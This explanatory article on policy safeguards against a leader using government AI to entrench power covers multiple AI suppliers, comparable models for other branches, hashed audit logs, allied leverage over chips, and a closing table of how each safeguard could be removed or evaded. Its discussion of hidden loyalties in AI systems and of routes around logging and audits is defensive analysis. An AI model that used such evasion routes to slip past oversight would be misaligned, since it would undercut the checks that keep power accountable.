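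Having several suppliers also makes it easier to replace one that refuses an order, as the Pentagon's quick deal with OpenAI showed. So the law would have to set a minimum number of suppliers for each critical system and forbid the worst uses no matter who the supplier is. Otherwise, the president could keep only the most obedient one. The drawbacks are slower testing, systems that may not work well together, and three companies for foreign spies to attack.

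Other branches of government need strong models too. In the invented example of relative advantage, giving critics the same models helped them slightly more than capping the executive's chips did. A procurement law could require any developer that supplied a model to the executive to supply a comparable one to Congress, the courts, the GAO and the main opposition parties on the same day. These recipients would have to run it on machines the executive couldn't switch off.

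Sharing access to models is difficult because some are dangerous no matter who uses them. Forethought thinks the public should ideally have access to general skills such as strategic planning. It would limit weapons design and similar capabilities to a group that included auditors, safety institutes and the legislature, and several parties would monitor all use of them. In Forethought's view, giving only one actor access carries a very high risk of a coup, while public release could help terrorists and foreign enemies.

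Every additional copy of a model is another target for thieves, and a party headquarters is much easier to break into than an intelligence agency. Congress could instead host one copy for all the parties to use remotely, but it would have to prevent the people running the machine from reading the parties' questions, which would reveal each party's campaign strategy.

A committee also needs to know what to ask a model to get much use from it. Forethought's later proposals include training for legislators and judges, fellowships that bring in technical experts, and reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science until lawmakers closed it in 1995.

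### Logs that other branches can read

AI systems are in principle easier to audit than civil servants, because they leave records and often write out their reasoning. Yet government contracts often forbid the supplier to keep any data, so the company that built a system can't see how officials use it. Forethought wants agencies to log all their use of AI and to treat the logs as federal records. Software would flag suspicious activity to a congressional committee or to a court cleared to handle classified information.

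Suppose an official tells the tax agency's AI to pull the returns of 400 donors to one party. The log would show the instruction, the time and the account it came from. The president's staff might delete the entry, but if the agency had already sent Congress a hash of that day's log, auditors could later tell that someone had altered it, even if the contents were too secret to send. Auditors couldn't use the hashes to detect instructions that officials had given to a system that wasn't logged.

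The logs would hold private information about millions of citizens, and foreign spies would learn a lot from them. Reviewing alerts also takes time, which matters most in military work. Forethought's article concedes that some of its proposed rules may slow the government's adoption of AI. It favours those that would slow it least, arguing that a democracy also has to survive foreign competition.

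### What allies could withhold

An American president has no authority over the governments of the Netherlands and Taiwan, where the chip industry's key suppliers, ASML and TSMC, are based. If a president cancelled an election, those governments could stop shipments. Forethought lists supporting a chip supply chain spread over several countries as one way to distribute power over AI.

A halt in new chips would build pressure slowly, because the chips already in American data centres would keep working for years. But if the country's compute would otherwise have grown 2.6-fold in a year, in line with recent worldwide growth, a year without new chips would leave it with about 38 per cent of the compute it would have had. That loss would matter a great deal to a president racing China, but very little to one who only needed to get through the next election.

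The allies have much less power over the machines that run AI. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy report that Europe's major publicly known AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than a single site in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic. Washington could also retaliate, since ASML's machines contain American parts and Taiwan depends on American military support. An ally that put pressure on a president might lose more than it gained, so it would probably act only after an obvious seizure of power and might do nothing about slow, lawful entrenchment.

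Relying on allies is also risky for the United States. A partner could use the same leverage in a trade dispute, and China could cut off Taiwan's chips with a blockade. US administrations of both parties have therefore paid companies to build chip factories at home, which makes the supply more secure but weakens the allies' leverage.

### Which safeguards a leader could remove

Forethought expects a leader to have more trouble removing safeguards that other powerful people have an interest in keeping. Safeguards are easiest to lose when officials can weaken them secretly, for example by giving Congress a worse version of a model than the executive branch uses. The GAO could guard against this by running the same tests on both versions.

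| Safeguard | What it blocks | Who could remove it | Would people notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-of-five control of large training runs | A secret frontier run by one office | Anyone who can appoint three holders, or a designer who hides a flaw in the chips | New appointments, yes; a hidden flaw, probably not |
| Chip licences that any one of five holders can renew | One office disabling a critic's chips | All five holders together, or a legislature that shortens the list | Yes |
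| Checks using hashes | False claims about what a cluster did | A government that turns inspectors away | Yes, if the inspectors can speak publicly |
| Cap on the executive's share | Government control of most of the country's chips | The legislature, or a president who uses secret clusters or friendly companies | A repeal, yes; evasion, often not |
| Several AI suppliers | The same hidden loyalty in every system | Procurement officials, one contract at a time | Only if the contracts are public |
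| Comparable models for other branches and parties | Exclusive access | The executive and a compliant developer, by supplying a weaker version | Only with independent tests |
| Logs open to other branches | Unrecorded misuse of government AI | Agencies that delete entries or use unlogged systems | Deleted entries, yes; unlogged use, probably not |
| Allied hold on the supply chain | A lasting lead built on new chips | The allies themselves, or a president who moves production home | Yes, over several years |
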